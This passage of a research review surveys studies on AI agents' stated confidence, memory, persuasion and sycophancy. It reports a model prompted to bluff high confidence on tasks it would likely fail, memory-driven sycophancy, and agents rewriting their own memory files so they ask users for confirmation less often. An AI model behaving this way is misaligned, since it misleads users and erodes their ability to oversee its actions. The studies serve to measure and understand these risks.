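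Users also judge an agent by what it tells them about its chances of success. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that an agent can express confidence without having shown any competence. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, October 2026), the main reply to the earned-trust view, studies what happens when an agent benefits from being used, whether or not it succeeds.

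The game has two players, a user and an agent, and lasts two rounds. In each round the user has a task, and the agent privately learns its true chance of completing it, which is 85% for an easy task and 15% for a hard one. It reports either high or low confidence. The user then decides whether to delegate, with these payoffs:

| What happens | User receives | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| The user does the task herself | 0.50 | 0 |
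| She delegates and the agent succeeds | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| She delegates and the agent fails | −0.10 | 0.10 |

On average, delegating an easy task is worth 0.75 to the user and delegating a hard one is worth 0.05. Since the agent's fee is 0.10, she should delegate only the easy tasks, but the agent earns that fee on both kinds.

The user is uncertain about both the agent's honesty and its ability. An honest agent always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20% easy. A single report can improve the agent's reputation for one quality and damage its reputation for the other. Suppose the user thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is able, and that strategic agents always report high confidence. A report of low confidence then proves that the agent is honest, but lowers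 the chance that it is able to 20%. Unless the user delegates the task, she doesn't learn whether the agent would have succeeded.

Arghal and colleagues proved that honest reporting is not an equilibrium, because an agent can gain by changing its strategy while the user keeps hers. Suppose the user expects every agent to be honest. She then takes high confidence to mean that the task is easy, and blames any failure on bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore report high confidence, collect the fee and fail without damaging its reputation. It has no reason to stay honest, so the user's expectation is wrong.

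If the user suspects bluffing, the agent can lose its next fee when it fails. Suppose the agent gives weight w to the first fee and 1 − w to the second. Bluffing on a hard task earns the first fee but keeps the second only if the agent succeeds, which has a 15% chance, so the bluff is worth w + 0.15(1 − w). Admitting low confidence gives up the first fee but secures the second, so it is worth 1 − w. Bluffing is better when w is above about 0.46. A more patient agent bluffs less, but it doesn't stop entirely, because if it never bluffed, the user would go back to blaming failures on bad luck.

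In the Confidence Game, a strategic agent whose reputation is strong enough to survive a failure bluffs on every hard task, however patient it is. This is a problem for the earned-trust view, because the good reputation that seems to justify more delegation also makes exaggeration safer. The user in the game updates her beliefs perfectly, so her carelessness isn't the cause. Patience can restrain the agent, but only while a failure would lose it the user's trust, whereas in Oberman's model patience makes an advisor more likely to build dependence.

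### When a language model plays the agent

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, play the agent and used a formula to simulate the user. They told the model its true chance of success and asked it to maximise its fees. Across 100 combinations of user beliefs and agent patience, the model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

The prompt stated the true chance, so the false reports were not errors of self-knowledge. But the prompt also told the model that it was strategic and that a strategic agent's report need not be true. The 56% therefore measures how the model pursued a goal it had been given, not how often it would exaggerate to an ordinary user. The rate also varied with the prompt's wording, ranging from 62% to 86% across four other versions.

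The model bluffed less than was optimal under the theory, apparently because it underestimated the user's trust. When the user was certain to delegate after a confident report, the model estimated the chance that she would at 68% on average. A model that predicted users better might bluff more.

In a second test, the model answered real mathematics questions and estimated its chance of being right. Of the answers it rated at 90% or higher, 87% were correct when it simply stated its confidence, but only 74% were correct when it played the game.

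The researchers then calculated how much of the gains from delegation a user would lose at the 56% rate by taking every report at face value. They defined those gains as the difference between working with an honest agent and working alone. On average across the different beliefs, the model's strategy eliminated 68% of them.

How much the user loses to bluffing depends heavily on the agent's ability. An honest, able agent raises her payoff by 0.20 per round, because 80% of tasks are easy for it and delegating each of those gains her 0.25. A strategic agent bluffs on 56% of hard tasks in the first round and on all of them in the second, when it has no future fee to protect, for an average of 78%. Each bluff lowers her payoff by 0.45. An able agent's bluffing therefore loses her about 0.07 of the 0.20 (0.2 × 0.78 × 0.45). A less able agent would gain her only 0.05 if it were honest, but its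 bluffing loses her 0.28 (0.8 × 0.78 × 0.45), so she would be better off without it.

Scepticism recovers 29% of the average loss. The other 71% comes from lost information, because a user who hears the same confident report for easy and hard tasks can't tell the tasks apart, however well she understands the agent's motives.

Real users have protections that the game leaves out. They can inspect work before accepting it, stop an agent halfway, or try it on a task whose answer they know. Claude Code also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which an agent that only bluffed would have no reason to do. Still, Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be asking at the right moments. The game is most relevant when users can't easily check the work and the agent's training rewards it for being used.

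### Data that would separate the explanations

In the Confidence Game, a failure reduces trust whenever it is evidence of bluffing or low ability, whereas in Oberman's model, reliance grows whether or not the advice is good. The experiment by Biswas and colleagues favours the first assumption, since people's beliefs responded to results. A small study suggests the second may also be partly true.

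In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) showed 56 people an AI's answers to seven questions about videos. Most of the participants were studying computing. After each answer, they rated their trust and said whether, on a similar task, they would reject the AI's help, use it but check the result, or delegate fully. Higher trust strongly predicted more delegation. But among people with the same level of trust, the odds of choosing a more hands-off option rose by 22% with each successive task (95% confidence interval 2% to 45%).

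Habit could explain this, but so could tiredness or learning. The choices were also hypothetical, and the researchers treat the result as exploratory. Most participants remained cautious. Even when participants gave the highest trust rating, they chose to check the result more often (37 times) than to delegate fully (27 times).

The three accounts make different predictions about what happens over a longer period:

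| | Earned trust | Oberman's model | Confidence Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes a visible mistake | Delegation falls, especially on similar tasks | The mistake itself has no effect on reliance | Delegation falls if the agent's reputation is weak, but may survive if it is strong |
| The agent's reliability stays the same for months | Delegation levels off when trust matches reliability | Reliance keeps growing until it fades as fast as it builds, even if reliability is poor | A strategic agent exaggerates most where its reputation can survive a failure |

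To test these predictions, researchers would need to follow the same people from their first session, including those who quit, and record how much they delegate before and after each failure. Averages for users at different levels of experience aren't enough. Researchers could also randomly assign people to agents that are right 70% or 95% of the time. The group with the more accurate agent should come to delegate more if delegation reflects earned trust, but about the same amount as the other group if it grows mainly through habit. Asking about trust separately would show whether delegation had grown faster than trust.

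Testing for exaggeration requires comparing an agent's stated confidence with its results, including on tasks that users chose not to delegate. Someone would have to run the agent on those tasks anyway to find out whether it would have failed.

The change to Claude Code's default allows an easier test. It moved many users to automatic review without their asking, and some will have switched back to approving each action. If users' trust depends on results, they should be most likely to switch back soon after the agent makes a mistake.

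## Does remembering a user increase influence over that user?

To separate the effect of memory from that of repeated use, researchers can give memory to a random half of a group, have everyone use the assistant equally often, and ask the same question after every session. They can then fit a regression, a formula that divides the change in people's answers into parts:

Y = b0 + b1 × M + b2 × t + b3 × (M × t) + u + v × t + error

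Y is one person's answer after one session, such as a rating from 1 to 7 of how strongly they agree that they would act on the advice. M is 1 for people whose assistant has memory and 0 for everyone else, and t is the number of earlier sessions. The terms u and v allow each person to have a different starting level and rate of change.

The session term, b2, is the change per session without memory, so it measures the effect of repeated use. The product term, b3, is the extra change per session that memory adds. Suppose everyone starts at 4, and answers rise by 0.1 per session without memory and by 0.15 with it. After 20 more sessions, people without memory average 6 and people with it average 7. Comparing the memory group with newcomers would show a difference of 3 points, but repeated use accounts for 2 of them.

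The remaining term, b1, is the gap between the two groups at the first session. The software has no notes on anyone yet, so any gap must come from chance or from some difference between the groups other than memory.

### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, ran a trial of this kind at Google DeepMind. For five days in a row, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships with other people for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. The control version started afresh every day. The memory version received a summary of the person's earlier sessions. The survey version received a profile based on a long questionnaire about personality, values, work and life events, which every participant had filled in beforehand.

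The survey group helps separate the effect of having personal information from the effect of collecting it in conversation. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the memory version 0.80 points more personalised than the control version, and the survey version 0.94 points more personalised than the control.

After each session, participants chose which of seven pictures of overlapping circles best showed their relationship with the chatbot. Closeness rose in every group, by about 0.15 steps per session (d = 0.19, in standard deviations of the variation left after allowing for each person's own level and trend). Memory added 0.03 steps per session, which was not distinguishable from zero. People also rated the chatbot as more competent and more useful each day, and memory had no detectable effect on those increases.

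This is good evidence that people come to feel closer to a chatbot that doesn't remember them, but weaker evidence that memory makes no difference. Memory's estimated contribution was 0.03 steps per session with a standard error of 0.03, so the data are compatible with a contribution between about −0.03 and 0.09. At the top of that range, memory would make closeness grow 60% faster.

### Suggestions and personal details

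Someone can feel close to a chatbot and still ignore its advice, so Akbulut and colleagues measured reliance directly with an unrelated task at the end of the week. Participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip, believing they would earn 10 cents for each workable use and another $2 if every use was workable. They could copy from 20 suggestions in an AI assistant's window. Ten were workable, such as resetting a router, and ten were supposedly impossible, such as slicing bread.

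On average, the memory group accepted 0.12 more impossible suggestions than the control group, a difference consistent with chance. It also accepted 0.48 more workable ones (d = 0.17, p = 0.027). If both estimates are right, memory increased reliance mainly where the advice was good, which is consistent with calibrated trust. However, the result for workable suggestions is exploratory and was not corrected for multiple tests. In addition, some of the uses classed as impossible are possible. For example, a magnetised paperclip can replace a compass needle.

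Everyone saw the same suggestions, so memory could affect people's choices only through trust built earlier in the week. The task doesn't test whether advice that draws on a person's history is more persuasive.

Memory may have had a clearer effect on how much people revealed about themselves, though this result is exploratory too. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to count the opinions, experiences, feelings and facts that participants shared. The count rose by 0.16 per session in the control group and by 0.25 in the memory group. The memory group did not rate its conversations as any more intimate, so people may have shared more without noticing.

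The daily topics may explain part of the rise in both groups, since the list starts with the ideal relationship and ends with planning a difficult conversation. They can't easily explain the difference between the groups, because both had the same topics.

Other work also links memory to disclosure. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) reports that long-term memory in CareCall, a system used for public health check-ins, supported familiarity and led people to disclose more about their health. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) followed people over repeated sessions and found that those who felt remembered tended to disclose more in the next session. But people were also more likely to feel remembered if they already enjoyed the conversations and had disclosed a lot, so without random assignment it is hard to tell whether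 feeling remembered increased disclosure or resulted from it.

Disclosure matters because a person who reveals more this week gives the system more to remember and use next week, even if their decisions haven't changed yet.

### Advice from a chatbot told to personalise

Akbulut and colleagues also asked participants each day whether they would act on the chatbot's advice. This was the trial's most direct measure of influence. Personalisation seemed to reduce influence in the first session, when the memory group scored 0.34 points lower than the control group on a seven-point scale and the survey group scored 0.39 points lower.

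The memory version had no memories on the first day, so memory can't explain its lower score. But, as Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge, it already had the same personalisation instructions as the survey version. These included the words "very few of your responses should be generic", while the control version had no such instruction. A model that tries to avoid generic advice before it has any personal details may give odd advice.

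The researchers suggest that people resist a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. That could explain the survey group's answers, but it is unlikely to explain the memory group's.

The instructions stayed in place all week, so the overall difference between the memory and control groups could come partly from the instructions. The product term is less affected, because the memories accumulated while the instructions stayed the same. Willingness to act on advice rose by 0.08 points per session in the control group. Memory added 0.02 to this rise, which was not distinguishable from zero. The survey profile added 0.05 (p = 0.046). A second control group, with the same instructions and an empty memory, would have better isolated the effect of memory.

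The trial also tested whether using a chatbot changes how people feel about human advisers. After the week, participants in the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends or experts for advice. The survey group showed no such decline, and ended 0.30 points more comfortable with experts than the control group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with a ready-made profile feels more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person.

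If talking to the chatbot caused the decline, a system doesn't need to remember people to draw them away from human advisers. But every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't rule out other causes. For example, five days of thinking about conflict and boundaries might make anyone warier of asking a friend for help.

Over the week, participants became more willing to say that seeking advice or care from a chatbot is acceptable, but this acceptance was lower in the memory group than in the control group. The difference in instructions could have contributed to this gap too.

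### Four weeks with or without a chat history

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran a longer trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). About 2,000 British adults talked to a version of Meta's Llama model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers mainly studied warmth, so they altered the model's internal activity to make it act anywhere from cold and formal to eager for a relationship. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and gave half of them a model that received summaries of their earlier conversations.

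The regression includes the product of memory and time, so it can separate the effect of memory from the effect of repeated use. Participants noticed the memory. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, people with memory gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, and people without it gave 33.0. Memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful participants found the model, or on their emotional or social health.

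Memory did change how people thought about AI. It slightly shifted their view of the model from tool towards friend, by 3 points out of 100, and made AI assistants seem more conscious to them, by 4.5 points. Warmth had much larger effects on both measures, at 14 and 11 points. A warm manner could also be mistaken for memory to some extent. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a warm model rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a cold one.

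Discussing personal matters with the AI made people rely on it more than discussing policy did. Kirk and colleagues asked participants each week whether they wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions, and whether they had used its information or advice. The personal group scored 7 points higher than the policy group in the first week and 10 points higher in the fourth. An assistant may therefore gain more influence from the problems people bring to it than from a record of past conversations.

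The trial also tested influence directly. Each week, participants talked with the model about a moral dilemma and about whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues reserved those results for another paper, so their published findings are more about attachment, wellbeing and beliefs about AI than about decisions.

### Personal data and persuasion

*What We Risk When AI Systems Remember* (Ireri, 2025) suggests that remembering a user could increase a system's influence, because the system has more personal details to use in its arguments and tailored arguments are more persuasive. Several experiments have tested whether tailoring makes arguments more persuasive, but their results differ considerably.

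In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models argued for political positions with nearly 77,000 British adults. A model with only a basic instruction to persuade shifted opinions by about 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Personalising the arguments added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point. The details used for personalisation included people's initial opinions, their reasons for holding them and, in some tests, their age, gender and politics. Telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence added 2.3 points.

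*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reported a much larger effect. In the study, 900 people debated a social or political question for about ten minutes with either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than when they debated a person without the details.

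That comparison both replaces a human with GPT-4 and adds the personal details. Without the details, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22% compared with a human, a difference that was not statistically significant. Dividing the odds ratio with the details (1.812) by the ratio without them (1.219) gives about 1.49, so adding the details raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%.

Salvi and colleagues originally described this difference as significant (p = 0.04) because of a calculation error. Their *Author Correction* (September 2026) gives p = 0.07 and a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The experiment is therefore compatible with both a large effect of personalisation and one as small as Hackenburg's.

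*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) tested written messages instead of conversations. In the first study, a language model wrote one iPhone advertisement for outgoing people and another for reserved people, and 120 participants said which they found more effective. For each standard deviation increase in extraversion, preference for the outgoing version rose by 0.40 standard deviations. In a repeat with 471 people, it rose by 0.29. Tailoring to agreeableness had no detectable effect in either study.

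This method makes tailoring look more powerful because it compares a message written for someone like the reader with one written for their opposite. An ordinary advertisement would probably fall between the two. Participants also rated the advertisements side by side, which does not show that the advertisements changed their minds about anything.

Ireri also cites an unpublished experiment on Reddit in which personalised AI messages were up to six times as persuasive as messages written by people. Like the 81% figure, this compares a personalised AI with humans, so it can't show how much the personalisation contributed.

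Experiments on opinions and advertisements may also miss the advice for which memory is most useful. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. In half of the advice conditions, the model received the person's demographic details, survey answers and answers to questions about the area they chose. Two to three weeks later, 77.7% of people whose model had this information said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% of those whose model did not.

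| Experiment | Personal information | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Initial opinion and reasons; sometimes demographics and politics | The same kind of AI without the information | +0.43 points of opinion change |
| Salvi and colleagues, original headline | Six demographic and political details | A human debater without the details | +81% in the odds of greater agreement |
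| Salvi and colleagues, corrected comparison | The same six details | GPT-4 without the details | +49%, not statistically significant |
| Matz and colleagues, first study | One personality trait | A message written for the opposite trait | 0.40 standard deviations for extraversion |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Survey answers, including some about the chosen area | GPT-4o without the information | +4.1 points in reported advice-following |

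The experiments that compare an AI with and without personal information point to an effect that is small or too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Luettgau's 4.1-point difference is the most relevant to an assistant with memory because it concerns what people said they had done, but it is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 8 points. People may also have overreported following the chatbot's advice, since 59.5% of the control group said they had followed it too.

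Personal details probably matter most when they change what the best advice is. In the savings example, the saver's age and politics matter little, but the plan to buy a car changes the recommendation. The saver might follow that recommendation more readily because it is better, in which case the extra influence would benefit them. Researchers who count only how often people follow advice can't distinguish this from manipulation. If memory made the model more agreeable, that could also increase the model's influence while making its advice worse.

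### Randomising memory and authority together

None of these experiments let the AI act for the participants. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) comes closest to testing memory and authority together. It varied the type of personalisation and how much an agent could do by itself, and found that the agent's autonomy changed how personalisation affected privacy concerns and trust. These attitudes don't measure the agent's influence, since someone may distrust an agent that still controls their bank account.

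A fuller test would randomly assign people to the four systems in the savings example, which differ in whether they have memory and whether they have authority to act. The regression would need a second switch, A, for authority. The coefficient on M × A would show whether memory has a different effect when the system can act, and the coefficient on M × A × t would show whether that difference grows with use.

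A study would also have to measure what the system does on the user's behalf. Researchers could ask savers privately where they want their money, then check where it ends up. Asking users only how much they trust the system would not reveal that an agent had moved their money based on an old note while they were content and paying no attention.

Such a trial would have to be large. With equal groups, the joint effect of memory and authority has twice the standard error of memory's average effect, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many people. That may be one reason researchers have usually studied memory and authority separately.

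### From five days to years

Akbulut and colleagues designed the DeepMind trial to detect differences of about 0.30 standard deviations, though slightly fewer people completed it than they had planned for. If a few days of memory had made people feel much closer to the chatbot or accept bad suggestions much more readily, the trial would probably have detected it. It could easily have missed a smaller effect that builds up over months.

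The memory was also small. By the last day it summarised only four conversations, or little more than an hour of talk, all about relationships. An assistant that someone has used for a year may have information about their health, work, money and family, and can bring it up when they face a decision. In real use, memory grows with the number of sessions, but the regression treats it as either on or off (M).

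The five-day trend also can't be extended in a straight line. Average closeness was a little over 4 on the seven-step scale, and at 0.15 steps per session it would reach the top in about 19 more sessions. Kirk's four-week trial suggests that such trends can change direction. Participants' feeling that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points out of 100 per week across all groups, while their sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by 1.9. These measures differ from the circles in the DeepMind trial, but they show that different parts of a relationship can move in opposite directions.

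The effect of repeated use also depends on how well the system performs. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tracked how often an assistant changed people's minds when they disagreed with it. Over four trials with feedback, this rate rose from 80% to 95% for a helpful assistant and fell from 56% to 35% for an unhelpful one. The unhelpful assistant still persuaded 61% of people in a final trial, where they were less sure of their own answers. People rarely get such quick feedback on relationship advice, so five days may be long enough to build trust but too short to discover that the advice was bad.

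Whether small effects add up depends on how fast they fade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the opinion change from a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), 14% of the AI's effect remained when the researchers contacted participants again, and they could no longer detect an effect on charitable donations after about four and a half months.

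If each conversation adds an effect x, and a share r of the accumulated effect survives until the next one, the total levels off at:

total = x / (1 − r)

With 40% of the effect surviving each month, monthly conversations would raise personalisation's extra 0.43 points to about 0.7. Weekly conversations would raise it to about 2.3, because about 81% would survive from one week to the next. These estimates assume that the effect of personalisation fades at the same rate as the rest and that each conversation works as well as the first. They would be too high if people get used to the arguments. Still, frequent use could make a small effect noticeable, even if most of the effect of any single conversation fades.

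*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session. Longer studies exist, but they haven't settled the question. *Voice Agents* (2026) describes a project that followed fifteen older adults' use of a voice assistant at home for eighteen months. The project aimed to study changes in their thinking and did not test the effect of the assistant's memory.

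Companies could run a much longer trial by choosing at random which new users get memory first. In the DeepMind trial, everyone who stayed to the end completed five sessions, but outside a trial people decide how often to return. If memory makes an assistant more convenient, people may use it more, which could increase its influence. To include that effect, companies would need to compare the groups after a set time, such as a year, rather than after a set number of sessions, such as 100 per user.

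## Does stored memory distort the system's later judgement?

Stored memory can distort an assistant's later answers. Suppose a user says something false and the software saves it as a note. In a later session, the software gives the model that note along with a new question, and the model relies on the note. Its answer agrees with the note, and the software stores a record of that answer too. The next session then starts with two notes that support the same mistake.

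In an example from *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an organising consultant tells an AI agent that people should catalogue all their belongings and never throw any away, a method the consultant calls Sentimental Archiving. The agent notes in its user profile that the user prefers this method. In a new chat, the consultant asks for a short guide for clients with cluttered rooms and doesn't mention the method. In the guide, the agent tells clients to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving, although professional organisers usually recommend discarding or donating things.

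Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, write the path from an old conversation to a new answer in three steps:

M = Extract(D)

R = Retrieve(q, M)

y = G(q, R)

D is the past conversations, M the stored memories, q the new question, R the memories the software retrieves for q, and y the model's answer. Then q and y become part of D, and the cycle repeats.

The consultant's belief can cause problems at each step. During extraction, the agent may record an opinion as a fact, or leave out an objection it raised at the time. During retrieval, the software may bring up the note for a question about clients, who have their own preferences. When the model uses the note, it may recommend the method when it would otherwise have given standard advice. The note itself can be accurate, since the consultant does prefer this method, and it would help with a question about their own attic.

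Agreement with a user is therefore not always sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophancy only when the model endorses a claim it should have corrected or qualified.

### How much more agreeable models become

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real use. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, averaging about 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten stories adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writers to be in the wrong. Each story ended with the question of whether the writer was at fault, and an answer counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint at any fault.

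Each model answered with no context, with a student's raw conversations, and with a short memory profile distilled from them:

| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | Change with raw conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
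| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The profile had the largest effect in three models, but unlike the raw conversations, it came with an instruction to personalise, which may account for some of the 45 points. Conversations unrelated to the student also raised agreement, by 15 points in Llama and 9 in Gemini. How well a model understood the student's personality made no detectable difference.

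Much of the effect seems to come from having a profile at all. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, among questions where personal context produced sycophancy, 57.8% drew sycophantic answers with at least three-quarters of the user profiles tested, and only 5.5% depended on a few particular profiles.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller effect with their stricter definition. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A conversation with a different user also raised it, while long analytical text on other subjects lowered it slightly.

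*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 questions that called for an objective answer, and gave them stored memories of the user's beliefs. A model failed a case if at least one of its three answers was sycophantic. The median failure rate was about 97%, but the researchers had used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. GPT-5.2, the best performer, failed 36% of cases when judged on one answer and 59% when judged on three.

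Two control tests are more informative than the headline result. With memory switched off, five of the models still failed about 30% of the time on average. That figure may be slightly too high, because the AI judge could see the memories and might have counted answers as failures when they matched by chance. When the researchers replaced the memories for 50 questions with those from another case, failure rates fell from 59–100% to 6–42%. This shows that the content of the memories mattered, probably because the search had matched them so closely to the questions.

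### What extraction leaves out

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which step causes the distortion. Their benchmark, MIST, contains simulated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception about science, medicine or morals. A model then answers a related question after seeing either the whole conversation or the notes that a commercial memory product extracted from it. The researchers counted how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had got right with no context.

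On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when given the whole conversation. With notes from three memory products, the rate was 18.1% (Zep), 34.3% (MemOS) and 41.2% (Mem0). Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2% with Mem0. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

The notes and the conversation differ in content, but also in how the software presents them. Bensal and colleagues therefore varied the two separately. On the moral questions, the rates were:

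| What the model saw | With minimal instructions | Presented as memories |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted notes | 27.7% | 31.2% |

Replacing the conversation with extracted notes added 10 to 15 points. Labelling the same conversation as memory, without changing its text, added 3 to 9, so the label alone made the model defer to it more.

Extraction does harm mainly by recording the user's side of an argument and dropping the assistant's reply. Mem0 kept an average of 1.3 notes per moral conversation. Its sycophancy rate was 43.7% when the assistant in the original conversation had supported the user's mistake and 42.1% when the assistant had challenged it, so the challenge had almost no lasting effect. Zep keeps more of what the assistant said, and its rate was 24.8% after support and 15.7% after a challenge. If the consultant's agent had argued against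 Sentimental Archiving, a system like Mem0 might still have stored only the consultant's view.

A correction had much more effect when it came from the user. When the simulated user admitted the mistake during the conversation, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%. Memory could also improve answers when the user had been right, though the moral test of this used few questions because the model seldom got moral questions wrong on its own.

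### Irrelevant notes and misplaced trust

Retrieval can make answers worse even if every note is accurate. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with four memory methods, using questions that did not call for personal details, false statements that invited agreement, and sets of related questions that could produce repetitive answers. Models with memory scored 26% to 61% lower than the same models without it. The simplest method, which searches stored text for similar passages, generally lowered scores less than products that build elaborate profiles.

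The software often retrieved memories for questions unrelated to them, when it should have retrieved none. The models also gave each word fragment in the memories, on average, more than twice as much attention as each fragment in the question. Attention is the weight a model places on each piece of text, and it only roughly indicates what determined the answer.

Stricter retrieval reduces sycophancy but also blocks helpful memories. When Pulipaka and colleagues required a closer match between a memory and the question, the average rate of sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%. But the rate of failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%, which is little better than having no memory. Having a second model select the relevant memories barely changed sycophancy, because a user's false belief about a subject is relevant to questions about it.

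The last step can fail even when the earlier steps have worked. Xiang and colleagues asked models factual questions, then repeated them with a remembered claim that pointed to a wrong answer. For example, a question about whether the Great Wall is visible from space might come with a memory that the user's school taught them it was. With such memories added, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%. The memory could be an accurate record of what the school taught, but the model wrongly treats it as evidence about the wall.

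Keeping the whole conversation in memory doesn't always prevent distorted judgement. Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered 49% of factual questions correctly without memory and 31% with the complete earlier dialogue. GPT-5.2 handled full conversations much better in MIST, so the damage they cause seems to depend heavily on the model.

### When the agent decides what to save

The experiments so far supplied the memories or used a separate product to extract them. Mao and colleagues let the agents decide what to write. Their Personal Agent Sycophancy Benchmark has 1,600 tasks, and they ran it with 16 models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each task, a simulated user works a doubtful claim into a five-turn chat. The researchers then erase the conversation, keep the agent's files, and ask three neutral questions in a new chat.

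The later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% where it had not. The agents chose what to save, so the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, an agent that finds a claim convincing may be more likely both to save it and to agree with it later. The gap of 32.5 points falls to 28.4 when comparing only runs of the same task, and to 25.3 when comparing only runs with the same model and program. Neither comparison fully accounts for differences between the groups, but the gap appeared in all 32 combinations of model and program.

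Agents also strengthened claims as they wrote them down. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user did by presenting it as a settled preference, a fact or a standard procedure. In 25%, the note did not show that the claim came from the user.

Wording strongly affected what agents saved. OpenClaw saved 7% of claims that the user presented as personal opinions and 77% of those presented as a method for future tasks. An agent would be much more likely to save the consultant's advice if the consultant called it their standard procedure.

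A saved claim could also affect answers about other subjects. When the later questions came from a different field, the failure rate was 17.8% without a saved note and 43.4% with one.

### Routine chats that weaken confirmation

Stored memory can affect an agent's actions as well as its advice. For example, a note about permissions can change what the agent does without asking the user. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) examined whether ordinary conversation produces such notes in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*. They wrote 24-turn exchanges of everyday assistance in English and Chinese, with no attacker and no harmful request. They ran these in OpenClaw with four models and checked what had changed in the agent's files.

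Each changed file received a rating from 0 to 3 for how far it weakened the need for confirmation (A), widened the use of tools (T) and encouraged action without checks (U). The Harm Score adds these up across files:

Harm Score = sum of weight × (A + T + U) / 3

The weight is 3 for files that govern the agent most directly, such as long-term memory and core instructions, 2 for profiles, and 1 for temporary notes. Suppose a user tells a savings agent "no need to check with me on this one", and the agent writes in its long-term memory that the user prefers not to be asked. If that change rates 2 for confirmation, 0 for tools and 1 for unchecked action, it adds 3 to the score.

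Average scores for routine conversations ranged from 3.90 with Grok 4.20 to 6.66 with MiniMax M2.7. Most of the risky changes were in memory files, and they often turned a remark about one task into a default for future tasks, including defaults to ask for less confirmation. Outsiders can also plant harmful notes, but for three of the four models, even the most effective planted notes scored less than half a point higher than routine conversations.

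These scores show that the agents recorded risky habits, not that they later acted on them. The researchers also built the conversations around seven patterns where the problem was likely to appear, including one they call confirmation erosion, rather than sampling daily life at random. When they based 50 conversations on real chats instead, scores were lower but still above zero for every model. Human reviewers checked 40 changes and agreed with most of the serious warnings, but considered many others minor.

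Even so, the result is directly relevant to delegated action. A confirmation prompt protects the saver only while the agent still shows it, and the agents in this experiment could edit the files that influence when they ask for confirmation.

### How errors reproduce

Repeated rewriting can make a small error rate matter. Suppose that each time an agent updates its notes, it turns a true note false with probability a and corrects a false one with probability c. The share of false notes eventually settles at:

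share false = a / (a + c)

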